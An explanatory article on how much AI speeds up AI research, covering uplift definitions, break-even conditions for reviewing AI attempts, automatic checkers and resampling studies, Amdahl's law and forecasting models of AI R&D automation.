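# When AI gives no uplift to AI research, however many copies run and however fast

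## What it means for AI to give no uplift

AI research and development is the research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. Companies increasingly use AI systems for this work, and *uplift* is the factor by which the work goes faster or better with AI than without it. An uplift of 2 means a job takes half the time, or the same hours yield twice as much. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. On some research tasks, uplift stays at 1 no matter how many AI systems a company runs or how fast they run, because none of them does the task well enough for a person to benefit from using it.

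Suppose a company's training run for a large model has gone smoothly for three weeks when a familiar problem appears. The loss, a running measure of the model's error, jumps and does not come back down. The cause might be a bad batch of data, a faulty chip, a number that overflowed in low-precision arithmetic, or a learning rate too high for this stage of training. An experienced researcher would need sixteen working hours to find it. She asks an AI model for help, but every suggestion is one she has already ruled out or one that does not fit the logs. She finds the cause herself, and it still takes her sixteen hours.

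A thousand copies of the model running at once would give her a thousand lists of useless suggestions. If each copy ran thirty times faster, the lists would arrive in two seconds instead of a minute. The job would still take sixteen hours, because she was never waiting for the lists.

AI gives *no uplift* on a task when it adds nothing, no matter how many copies run or how fast, so people do best to ignore it. The AI lacks the competence the task requires. If more copies or a faster model would help, the researcher is instead short of computing power, which money can fix.

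An AI can give no uplift even if it is sometimes right. A thousand lists may well include the true cause of the jump, but if picking it out would take the researcher longer than sixteen hours, she is no better off. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers on behalf of the research institute Epoch AI. All four who discussed reliability worried that someone has to inspect an unreliable system's work, and that a slow inspection can cancel the benefit. Uplift also depends on the task. A model that is useless for diagnosing the run may write the researcher's plotting scripts perfectly well.

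### Three quantities that share one word

People who argue about uplift often mean different numbers by it. The simplest is the speedup on a single task, which is the time the task takes a person without AI divided by the time it takes with AI.

Researcher uplift covers everything a researcher does. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026), a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines a serial researcher uplift of X as AI being as useful as having all researchers work X times faster at every activity. A parallel uplift of X means AI is as useful as having X times as many researchers. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt describes serial uplift as the X at which a company would be indifferent between its present AI tools and having no AI but a staff that worked X times faster at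 everything, including meetings and thinking. He considers a parallel factor of X much less useful than a serial one.

The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress as a whole. It also depends on computing power, because experiments and training runs need chips no matter how fast the researchers work. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI development, uses a closely related measure, the "AI R&D progress multiplier", and estimates it at 250 for a system vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher.

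The time saved on a task can be a much larger factor than researcher uplift. Suppose a researcher works forty hours a week and spends four of them making charts. AI now makes the charts in a tenth of the time, so four hours become 24 minutes, and the time saved on that task is a factor of 10. Her old week of work now takes 36.4 hours. If she spends the freed hours on her usual mix of tasks, her researcher uplift is 40/36.4, or about 1.10.

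To get from there to the progress multiplier, one can borrow Greenblatt's rough formula for the speed of research:

speed of AI R&D = (serial researcher uplift)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If computing power stays the same and every colleague gets the same gain, AI R&D speeds up by a factor of 1.10^0.55, or about 1.053. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which faster charts don't enlarge. The progress multiplier is then ⅔ × 1.053 + ⅓, or about 1.035, so a tenfold gain on one task speeds up AI progress by about 3.5%. Greenblatt is unsure of his exponents and finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, which would put the multiplier in this example at about 1.02 or 1.05.

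At larger values, it matters a good deal which kind of uplift is measured. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that its staff estimated their productivity uplift from a model called Mythos Preview at about 4x, but it did not make clear which kind of uplift it meant. Greenblatt calculates that if it meant serial researcher uplift, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast as without AI. In that case, he would radically shorten his forecasts of how long it will take to automate AI research. His own low-confidence guess for serial uplift at the company was about 1.55.

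Even the time saved on tasks is hard to measure, because people change what they do once AI makes some of it faster. A METR (2026) note on this kind of substitution gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up writing documents, so documents are a task with no uplift.

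The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33% on old tasks. But the engineer has eight hours to fill, and now writes four documents and eight pull requests. Without AI that new day would have taken twelve hours, an uplift of 50% on new tasks. The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it comes to about 41%. METR shows that the ordering holds in general, under simplifying assumptions, for people who know how much AI helps them on each task and spend their time accordingly:

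uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The gap can be wide. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the three figures become 67%, 124% and 200%. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call the worst case a "Cadillac task", a job that people do only because AI has made it quick. One of them had started building personal apps with a coding agent. The agent cut months of work to minutes, but he had done almost no such programming before, which suggests that the apps had never been worth much to him.

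Workers' own estimates show a gap in the same direction. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. They reported a median change in speed of 3x, but the median change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR asked the question. Self-reports are weak evidence for the size of either change, but they do suggest that someone who reports saving a lot of time may mean a much smaller gain in useful output.

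### Why uplift should not fall below 1, and sometimes does

A researcher who knows that AI will slow her down can leave it alone. If a task takes her T hours without AI and A hours with it, she picks the smaller, and her uplift is

T ÷ min(T, A)

which is never less than 1. In the case of the unstable run, T is sixteen hours. If reading the model's suggestions would stretch the job to twenty, she ignores them, and her uplift is exactly 1. Cunningham and Whitfill build the same floor into their model by assuming that AI never raises the time cost of any task.

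The floor depends on her knowing A, and people often don't. She has to read some of the suggestions to learn that they are worthless, and half an hour of reading lowers her uplift to 16/16.5, or 0.97. The reading may still be worthwhile, since next month's model might be better. METR points out that people divide their time according to the uplift they perceive, and partly according to what they expect to learn. Kwa adds that convenience, company policy and enjoyment of working with AI can also lead people to use it where the uplift doesn't justify it.

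The best-known case of AI slowing people down is METR's early 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with the tools. A developer who thinks AI makes her 20% faster has no reason to stop using it, so her uplift can stay below 1, the level at which she works as fast as she would without AI.

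AI gives no uplift on a task when even the best use people could make of it would not help. A measured uplift below 1 shows that people used AI where they should have worked without it, or were still learning to use it. It does not by itself show that AI could not have helped.

### The tasks that make up AI R&D

Whether AI gives uplift should be assessed task by task, which requires a list of tasks. Owen compiled one from the eight researchers' accounts of their working days.

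| Area of work | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Forming hypotheses | Choosing a research direction; planning and prioritising experiments |
| Designing experiments | Building a first working version; making existing code faster or leaner; debugging |
| Running experiments | Allocating computing power and submitting jobs; watching training runs and fixing what breaks |
| Analysing results | Judging whether results bear out a hypothesis; working out why a system behaves as it does |
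| Communicating | Mostly informal exchange within a project, with papers often an afterthought |
| Studying other work | Mostly reading the literature at the start of a project |

Owen published the interviews in August 2024, so the participants' comments on AI's abilities describe models that companies have long since replaced. The list of what researchers do is much less dated. The participants spent a great deal of time on engineering and debugging and little dedicated time on forming hypotheses, though six of the eight called forming hypotheses extremely important. The time a task takes is therefore a poor guide to how much depends on it.

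The areas also overlap. Owen describes the work as a loop that can contain smaller loops, in which a researcher who finds a bug or an odd result forms hypotheses about its cause and devises experiments to test them. For example, the researcher with the unstable training run notices the jump while watching the run, guesses at causes, designs a test, runs it and interprets the result, all within what her calendar shows as one job.

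Whether AI gives uplift on a task depends on how the task is defined. A model may read logs quickly and well but be hopeless at explaining what they mean. It then gives some uplift on diagnosis as a whole, but if reading and explaining the logs are counted as separate tasks, it gives a large uplift on the first and none on the second. As METR observes, economics offers no canonical way to divide work into tasks. The finer division is more useful for finding where AI adds nothing.

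### From no uplift to supremacy

No uplift is the bottom of a scale. At the next level, AI makes people faster or better at work that still needs them. The upper levels come from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she defines three milestones for a whole sector of the economy by asking what would happen if its people disappeared. A sector reaches *adequacy* when losing its people would no longer cut output by 100%, because the machines could keep working, though poorly, without them. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow it more than losing all the humans, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the humans left.

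| Stage | If the AI disappeared | If the people disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| No uplift | Nothing would change | Work would stop |
| Help to people | Work would slow | Work would stop |
| Adequacy | Work would slow | Work would go on, perhaps at a crawl |
| Parity | Work would slow more than if the people went | Work would slow less than if the AI went |
| Supremacy | Work would slow drastically | Work would speed up |

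Farming shows why the table needs both columns. Cotra estimates that yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but they would fall by 100% without farmers, because the machines would sit idle. Farm machinery is therefore enormously helpful but still short of adequacy. Chess is at the opposite extreme, where a human who joins a strong program adds nothing to its play.

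Cotra places AI R&D as a whole on the second step. She thinks AI agents clearly add to productivity at AI companies, but that if they had to continue on their own, they would probably get stuck and progress would halt within weeks. She isn't confident in this, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code for years might advance the field a little. Nobody would find out, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that were barely capable of doing it.

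Other definitions set different thresholds. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies "AI R&D automation" to any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field, so automation begins as soon as AI gives useful help. Cotra's own "full automation of AI R&D" is somewhat beyond parity. It requires that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%.

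The same scale applies to a single task. A model might be able to diagnose the unstable run unaided, and prove its diagnosis by restarting the run successfully, but take a month to do it. The researcher needs two days, so she easily beats the model at its ordinary speed. At thirty times that speed, the model would finish in a day, leaving aside the wait for test runs. Because no uplift is defined as holding "at any number of copies and any speed", a model that can do a task alone and show that it has done it ranks above no uplift, however slow it is.

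The reverse does not hold, because AI can begin to help with a task long before it can do the task alone. The online essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists several unglamorous ways it may help: checking code for suspicious logic, pinpointing anomalies in data, and watching experiments and raising the alarm when something looks off. Suppose a new model still cannot explain the jump in the loss but reliably finds the training step where the trouble began, saving the researcher three of her sixteen hours. Her uplift on the task is 16/13, or about 1.23, even though she still does the other thirteen hours herself and the model could not fix the run without her.

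## Why more copies and more speed do not replace competence

The researcher with the unstable training run gains nothing from a thousand lists of suggestions because someone has to read them. Whether reading them would save time depends on the probability p that one AI attempt is good enough to use, the time v a person needs to judge one attempt, and the time T the task takes a person without AI.

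### When reviewing AI attempts saves time

Suppose she reviews one attempt after another until she finds a good one. On average she will review 1/p of them, which takes her v/p minutes. That beats doing the task herself only if v/p is less than T, or in other words if

p > v/T

She could be more cautious, and review a single attempt and then do the task herself if it fails. She always spends v, and with probability 1 − p she also spends T, so her expected time is v + (1 − p)T. This is less than T only if v is less than pT, which is the same condition. It doesn't help to give up after two attempts or after twenty. With a limit of k attempts, her expected time is

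[1 − (1 − p)^k] × v/p + (1 − p)^k × T

which is a weighted average of v/p and T, and so falls below T only when v/p does.

If a task takes a researcher eight hours (T = 480 minutes) and reviewing each of the model's attempts takes her an hour (v = 60), the break-even success chance is 60/480, or 12.5%. If the model succeeds 25% of the time, reviewing attempts until one succeeds takes 240 minutes on average, half the time she would need to do the task herself. If it succeeds 5% of the time, this takes 1,200 minutes on average. Even reviewing a single attempt and doing the task herself if it fails takes 516 minutes on average, so she should do the task herself from the start.

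The number of copies does not appear in the condition. A thousand copies produce a thousand attempts, each of which takes an hour to judge and is as likely to be wrong as the first. Speed doesn't appear either, although it would if she had to sit idle while the model worked. If she waited half an hour for each attempt, an attempt would take 90 minutes of her time, and the break-even chance would rise to 18.75%. Running the model thirty times faster would cut the wait to one minute and the break-even chance to 12.7%. That would make a model that succeeds 15% of the time useful, but one that succeeds 5% of the time would still be useless.

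Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied the same formulas to 220 tasks from *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of office work from 44 occupations. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's work, so the break-even chance of success was about 27%. An attempt counted as a success only if an expert rated it better than a professional's work.

| Model | Success chance | Speed relative to an expert, ignoring review | Uplift with one attempt, then by hand | Uplift with attempts until one succeeds |
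|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models and the only one that would have slowed the experts down. Even if its drafts had arrived instantly, the last figure in its row would still be 0.46. These figures are calculated from average times, and nobody timed experts working this way. Patwardhan and colleagues think the formula for repeated attempts understates how much the models help, because a person can improve the instructions after a failure and gets quicker at reviewing. They also leave out the harm from disastrous mistakes that reviewers miss, which would make the models look less helpful.

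### What an automatic checker changes

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers to describe an early stage in which AI speeds up research but human oversight still limits the pace. An obvious remedy is to let a checker do some of the reviewing. A checker is an automatic test, such as a software test suite or a second AI model, that accepts or rejects attempts before a person sees them.

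With a checker, the number of copies starts to matter. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a success chance of 5%, that comes to 64% for twenty attempts and 99.4% for a hundred. But the researcher also needs to know which attempt is right. If the checker accepts a fraction a of right attempts and a fraction f of wrong ones, the share of accepted attempts that are right is

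ap ÷ [ap + f(1 − p)]

and n has dropped out. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact success rate of a system that submits one of the accepted attempts at random. It is the share above multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts anything at all. More copies push that chance towards 1, and after that they add nothing.

When a person reviews only accepted attempts, this share replaces p in the break-even condition. Suppose the checker accepts every correct attempt and 10% of wrong ones, with T and v as before.

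| Success chance of one attempt | Share of accepted attempts that are right | Minutes if she reviews every attempt | Minutes if she reviews accepted attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 77% | 240 | 78 |
| 12.5% | 59% | 480 | 102 |
| 5% | 34% | 1,200 | 174 |
| 1.4% | 12.5% | about 4,260 | 480 |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 12,000 | 1,254 |

When the model has a 5% chance of success, the checker turns a task with no uplift into one that goes about 2.8 times faster. The model is no more competent than before, but the automatic checker rejects most of its failures, which lowers the break-even chance of success from 12.5% to about 1.4%.

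When 0.5% of its attempts are right, the model gives no uplift even with the checker. A thousand copies produce about five right attempts and about a hundred wrong ones that pass the checker. Ten thousand copies produce about fifty right attempts and a thousand wrong ones that pass. Either way, about one accepted attempt in 21 is right, and since each takes an hour to review, she would save time by doing the task herself. If the checker passed less than about 3.5% of wrong attempts, reviewing would again be faster.

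If the checker never accepts a wrong attempt, copies can stand in for competence as long as each attempt has some chance of being right. If that chance is 0.5%, the model needs 200 attempts on average, but the researcher reviews only one. Proof checkers for formal mathematics come closest to this. Large software tasks with thorough tests can come fairly close, as can research problems with an automatic score, such as those in the benchmark RE-Bench. For the unstable training run, the nearest equivalent is restarting the run with each proposed fix, which is accurate but uses a lot of computing power every time.

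### Experiments from 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much repeated attempts could help models that were weak even by the standards of the time. The models attempted each mathematics or programming problem up to 10,000 times. The researchers measured coverage, the fraction of problems for which at least one attempt was right.

Allowing more attempts greatly increased the share of problems solved at least once. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system then available fixed 43% with one attempt. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Automatic tests identified the successful attempts, so nobody had to read the failed ones.

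There were two exceptions. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, perhaps because they had trained on less code. With 95% confidence, that many failures on any one problem put p below about 0.03%, though they cannot prove that it is exactly zero. The other exception was mathematics problems with no automatic test, where the system had to choose an answer by majority vote or by using a model trained to score answers. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the selection method that improved most went only from choosing the right answer on 40.5% of problems to 41.4%.

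The automatic tests also had faults. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results on the same code. The tests for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems rejected solutions known to be correct. Running more attempts only partly makes up for such rejections, because it also produces more wrong attempts that pass. If the checker in the worked example rejected half of all correct attempts, the job with a 5% success chance would take 288 minutes instead of 174.

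Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the opposite fault, in which tests accept wrong answers. They used two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. They checked solutions with the original tests, then used the thorough tests to determine which solutions were correct. For example, one model, asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list, wrote one that also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original test contained only whole numbers.

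In one study, each model made at least 200 attempts per task on the first collection of tasks and 50 on the second. Among solutions that passed the tests, a larger share were wrong when the model was weaker. For some models, solutions that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could let those models catch up with GPT-4o as long as they relied on the same tests.

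Stroebl and colleagues then penalized mistakes. A right solution earned one point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost points, and computing power was treated as free. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tried. When the penalty was large enough, the best number of attempts was zero, so a model can give no uplift even if it sometimes succeeds and is free to run.

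Later attempts are worse than early ones because tasks differ in difficulty, even though the share of accepted attempts that are right on any given task does not change with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to Llama 3.1 8B in which 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. An attempt succeeds 87% of the time on an easy task and 13% on a hard one, and the tests reject three quarters of wrong attempts. An accepted solution is therefore right about 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% on a hard one. A single rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to about 83%, so a solution that passes on the tenth attempt is probably for a hard task and is more likely wrong than right.

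Iyengar checked the link between a model's ability and its checker's faults on both collections and a third, and found that the checker accepts a larger fraction of a better model's *wrong* attempts. Weaker models can still have more wrong solutions among those accepted, because they make so many more wrong attempts. So f is not a fixed property of a checker, and a company that measures f on an old model may find that a new model's mistakes are harder to catch.

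### Attempts that fail together

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n treats attempts as independent. But copies of one model share the same training and tend to get stuck on the same problems. Iyengar gives an example from data that Brown and colleagues released. On a set of 128 math problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. They actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

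Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula always overestimates coverage when attempts are correlated. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half of a researcher's tasks and never on the other half. Its average is 5%, so the formula predicts that a hundred attempts at each task would solve 99.4% of them, when they would actually solve about half. In the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, attempts at the same problem were almost independent, and the shortfall came from differences in difficulty between problems. The researcher therefore needs to know p for her particular task, and a model's average benchmark score may be a poor estimate of it.

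Under majority voting, adding copies of a model makes its most common answer more likely to win, even when that answer is wrong. Adding a different model helps if it can solve problems the first one can't, but Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B struggle with much the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates.

AI judges share errors too. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. A panel of judges can even be worse than one judge. Suppose a single judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a majority vote of several judges raises these figures to 88% and 26%. The panel accepts 1.1 times as many right answers but 1.3 times as many wrong ones, so a smaller share of what it accepts is right. Iyengar shows that when attempts are plentiful, whether more judging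 helps depends on which of these two factors is larger. By this test, using more real AI judges did not help on the mathematics problems but did help on GPQA, a set of science questions.

An AI checker may also miss errors because it doesn't look for them. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. The model could look up the true figures, at a stated cost for each lookup. In one comparison, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When told the true rate, the model looked up figures in every review and no error got through. When told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. This is a small experiment by one independent researcher on one model, with errors that he planted. It suggests that an AI checker's error rate depends on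 what it is told about the work, and that a thousand copies with the same instructions would all be liable to skip the same checks.

### Better checkers, and their limits

The 2024 findings need qualifying, because AI checkers have since become better at picking out good attempts, at least in software. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 real software faults for which hidden tests decide whether a fix works. The model tried to fix each fault eight times, and AI judges then chose one fix without seeing the hidden tests. The success rate rose from 67.0% with one attempt to 76.4%. Choosing a correct fix whenever there was one would have given 79.0%, so the judges achieved over three quarters of the possible gain. In 89% of the remaining failures, none of the eight attempts was right.

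Results elsewhere are less impressive. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an AI checker chose among three attempts, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The models averaged 76.1%, and perfect choices would have reached 84.4%. The checker's choices reached 78.2%, capturing only about a quarter of the possible gain. Good checking can add more when the models are weaker. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), two Qwen models attempted each fault sixteen times. Picking at random gave success rates of 22.6% and 39.6%, while perfect choices would have given 51.4% and 65.6%.

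Bay and Yearick conclude that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer, not producing one. The experiment with GPT-5.4 nano is a counterexample, since most of its remaining failures had no right answer to recognise. Whether production or recognition holds a system back depends on the task, the model and the number of attempts. Software is also a favourable case for recognition, because an AI judge can read the code and often run it. These experiments show that the right checker can raise p a good deal, but they do not establish the resulting uplift, because nobody measured how long a person would need to review the chosen fix.

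### Briefing, long tasks and partial results

The condition p > v/T leaves out the time it takes to explain the task to the AI. If the researcher spends b minutes on a briefing and then reviews attempts until one succeeds, she saves time only if

p > v/(T − b)

With a two-hour briefing, the break-even chance in the example rises from 12.5% to 16.7%. With a seven-hour briefing, even a model that always succeeds saves her no time. Lijo expresses this as a ceiling on the speedup, equal to T divided by the time spent briefing, waiting and checking. More copies don't raise this ceiling, and more speed raises it only by shortening the wait.

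Shortening the briefing is risky. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to an average of 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find data. When the briefing leaves out a fact, every copy has to guess at it, so the copies can all make the same error. Much of what a researcher knows about a training run, such as which warnings are harmless, isn't in any document she could paste in.

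Longer tasks lower p. If every step of a task must go right, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes 20 steps without a mistake 36% of the time and 100 steps 0.6% of the time. If review time stays at an eighth of human time, reviewing every attempt saves time on tasks of up to 40 steps. The checker in the example raises that limit to 83 steps. Improving the model's reliability from 95% to 99% per step would raise it to about 206 even without a checker, while extra copies alone would leave it at 40. This calculation assumes that the model never notices and repairs its own mistakes, which real agents sometimes do. Patwardhan and colleagues found that success rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, though longer tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

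The best reply to this pessimism is to split the task up. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of completing the eight-hour task, and the task consists of ten equal pieces that each take a person 48 minutes. If the chances are independent, the model succeeds at each piece about 74% of the time. A reviewer who spends six minutes checking each attempt at a piece, and has the model redo the bad ones, needs about 81 minutes in total, compared with 1,200 without the split. The model is no better, but the reviewer can catch each mistake before it spoils the rest of the work.

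Splitting the task helps only if she can judge each piece on its own. If every piece took 40 minutes to review because she had to reconstruct the context each time, the break-even chance would be 83% and the split would save her nothing. Some research tasks can hardly be split at all. A diagnosis of the unstable run might consist of ten inferences, but she may not know whether the third was sound until she has tested the conclusion. Splitting also takes time, and working out where to divide a research problem can be a large part of solving it.

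Finally, a failed attempt may still be of some use. Suppose the researcher reviews one attempt, and a failure saves her g minutes when she does the task herself. Reviewing pays if

pT + (1 − p)g > v

If an attempt has a 5% chance of success and takes her an hour to read, a failed attempt has to save her only about 38 minutes of the eight hours to make the reading worthwhile. Other experts most often judged GPT-5's losing entries on the office tasks acceptable but not as good as the professional's work. They judged only about 29% bad or catastrophic. Lijo recalculated GPT-5's uplift on these tasks for every assumption about how much of a failed draft people can reuse. With one attempt per task, the uplift ranges from 1.12 to 3.56.

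Because of partial results, AI therefore fails to give any uplift less often than the simple condition suggests, but these results do little to make extra copies worthwhile. If a wrong diagnosis of the training run still convinces the researcher that the data is fine, it may save her an hour of checking. If a second copy also concludes that the data is fine, its output takes her another hour to read and saves her no time.

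## How tasks without uplift limit a whole research programme

How much AI speeds up a researcher's whole week depends mostly on how much of that week they used to spend on tasks without uplift, such as diagnosing the unstable training run.

Computer engineers know the calculation as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share f of the work instantly, and people spend all their time on the rest, the work as a whole goes faster by a factor of

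1/(1 − f)

The factor is 2 if AI does half the work and 10 if it does 90%. The share f weights each task by the time it took people before they had AI. In the earlier example, making the charts instantly instead of ten times faster would raise the researcher's uplift only from 1.10 to 1.11.

If AI does its share s times faster than people rather than instantly, and people have to wait for it, the factor becomes

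1/[(1 − f) + f/s]

If AI can do 90% of the work (f = 90%) and does it ten times faster than people, the whole programme runs 5.3 times faster. The overall speedup rises to 9.2 times if the AI is a hundred times faster than people, and 9.9 times if it is a thousand times faster. It can't exceed 10 however fast the AI gets, but if AI learned to do half of the remaining tasks, that limit would rise to 20.

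When AI does 90% of the work people used to do, they spend their whole forty-hour week on the kinds of task that used to take four hours of it.

The law applies only to tasks that the programme needs and has to wait for. A slow background task, such as collecting ratings for a model that nobody will train until next month, may not delay anything.

### A forecast built on Amdahl's law

Thomas Kwa used the formula to forecast the automation of AI R&D in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note of February 2026. The forecast depends on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, f climbs an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never gets there. Rearranging Kwa's equation for the curve gives

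1/(1 − f) = 1 + (E/E₅₀)^v

where E is the effective compute of the best AI, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half of AI R&D, and v measures how readily extra effective compute turns into automation.

Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. If 1/v is 3, an AI at E₅₀ automates half the work and so doubles the labour available for research. An AI with eight times as much effective compute triples it. Multiplying labour by 100 means automating 99% of the work, which takes about 970,000 times as much effective compute as automating half. Kwa assumes that in early 2026 software was becoming five times more efficient each year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold. At those rates, going from 50% to 99% automation would take about 5.4 years.

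Three of his assumptions are deliberately conservative: AI never automates everything, its capabilities don't grow faster than exponentially on their own, and more automated work can't make up for a shortage of human work. The amount of AI labour therefore drops out of the equations. People are slower than AI, so they set the pace however many copies the company runs.

Kwa estimates that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI R&D in January 2026, for an uplift of 1.33 to 2. In his median simulation, the share reaches 99% in 2032. He built the model in about fifteen hours, calls its parameters educated guesses, and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. The date depends mainly on how steep the automation curve is and how quickly further software improvements get harder to find. Both parameters would have to be unfavourable to delay 99% automation past 2036.

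A hundredfold increase in labour raises research output by much less than a hundredfold. In Kwa's model, output depends on labour raised to a power, which is between about 0.1 and 0.35 for the ranges he uses. With computing power held fixed, 99% automation, which multiplies labour by 100, would therefore multiply research output by only 1.6 to 5. In most of his simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, but more of that increase comes from growth in computing power than from automation.

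The shape of the curve matters most for tasks without uplift. Kwa's intuition is that once AI does more than half of research, each further step in capability will automate a constant fraction of what is left, so every task will eventually be automated. If 5% of the work could never be automated, the gain in labour would be limited to a factor of 20, however much effective compute grew. Past data can't settle which is right because, as Kwa notes, there was hardly any automation before 2025 to test the model against.

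### The AI Futures Model, step by step

Kwa was simplifying the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which comes from the group behind AI 2027 and has 33 parameters to his eight. It treats coding as a large collection of tasks, each with its own threshold of effective compute, E_i. Below the threshold, AI's efficiency at the task is exactly zero. Above it, efficiency grows as a power law:

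η_i = η₀ × (E/E_i)^k

Here η₀ is the efficiency at the threshold, and k sets how fast it improves from there. The total labour on a task is then

G_i = H_i + η_i × C_i

where H_i is human labour and C_i is the computing power the company spends running AI on the task. More copies, or faster ones, raise C_i. But below the threshold η_i is zero, and zero times any number of copies is still zero. This is the definition of no uplift in the form of an equation.

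Real tasks don't switch on so sharply, and the equation leaves out both partial help and the time people spend on review.

The model next combines the tasks into a single quantity of coding labour. It uses a constant-elasticity formula, which economists use to describe how well one input can replace another:

L = (average of G_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

If ρ were 1, tasks would be interchangeable, and L would be a simple average. If ρ were a very large negative number, L would be close to the smallest G_i, so the scarcest task would set the total. The AI Futures Project sets ρ to −2, so an abundance of one task makes up only slightly for a shortage of another.

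Suppose a company has ten engineers on each of ten equal tasks. AI crosses the threshold on five tasks, and all hundred engineers then work on the other five, twenty to a task. The gain depends on how much AI labour the company puts into the five automated tasks.

| AI labour on each automated task, in engineers | Coding labour relative to before |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 |
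| Unlimited | 2.83 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 2%. If AI crossed the threshold on a sixth task, the last figure would rise to 3.95. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of economy-wide automation, likewise distinguishes between adding digital workers to tasks AI can do and expanding the set of tasks it can do.

With unlimited AI labour, the automated tasks add nothing to the average of G_i^ρ, because a huge number raised to the power −2 is practically zero. Each remaining task has 1/(1 − f) times as many people as before. With ρ = −2, the gain simplifies to

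(1 − f)^(−1.5)

At f = 50%, that is 2.83, compared with 2 under Amdahl's law. The extra factor of 1.41 comes from the model's assumption that abundant automated work can make up for scarce human work. This factor shrinks as ρ becomes more negative, and in the limit the result matches Amdahl's law.

Finally, the model takes the square root of L, because labour in parallel is worth less than labour at higher speed. If fifty engineers join fifty others on a set of diagnoses, the work doesn't go twice as fast. One reason is that a discovery is worth little the second time a team makes it (Trammell, 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*).

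| Share of tasks AI can do | Amdahl's law | AI Futures formula | After the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.54 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.83 | 1.68 |
| 75% | 4 | 8 | 2.83 |
| 90% | 10 | 31.6 | 5.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 31.6 |

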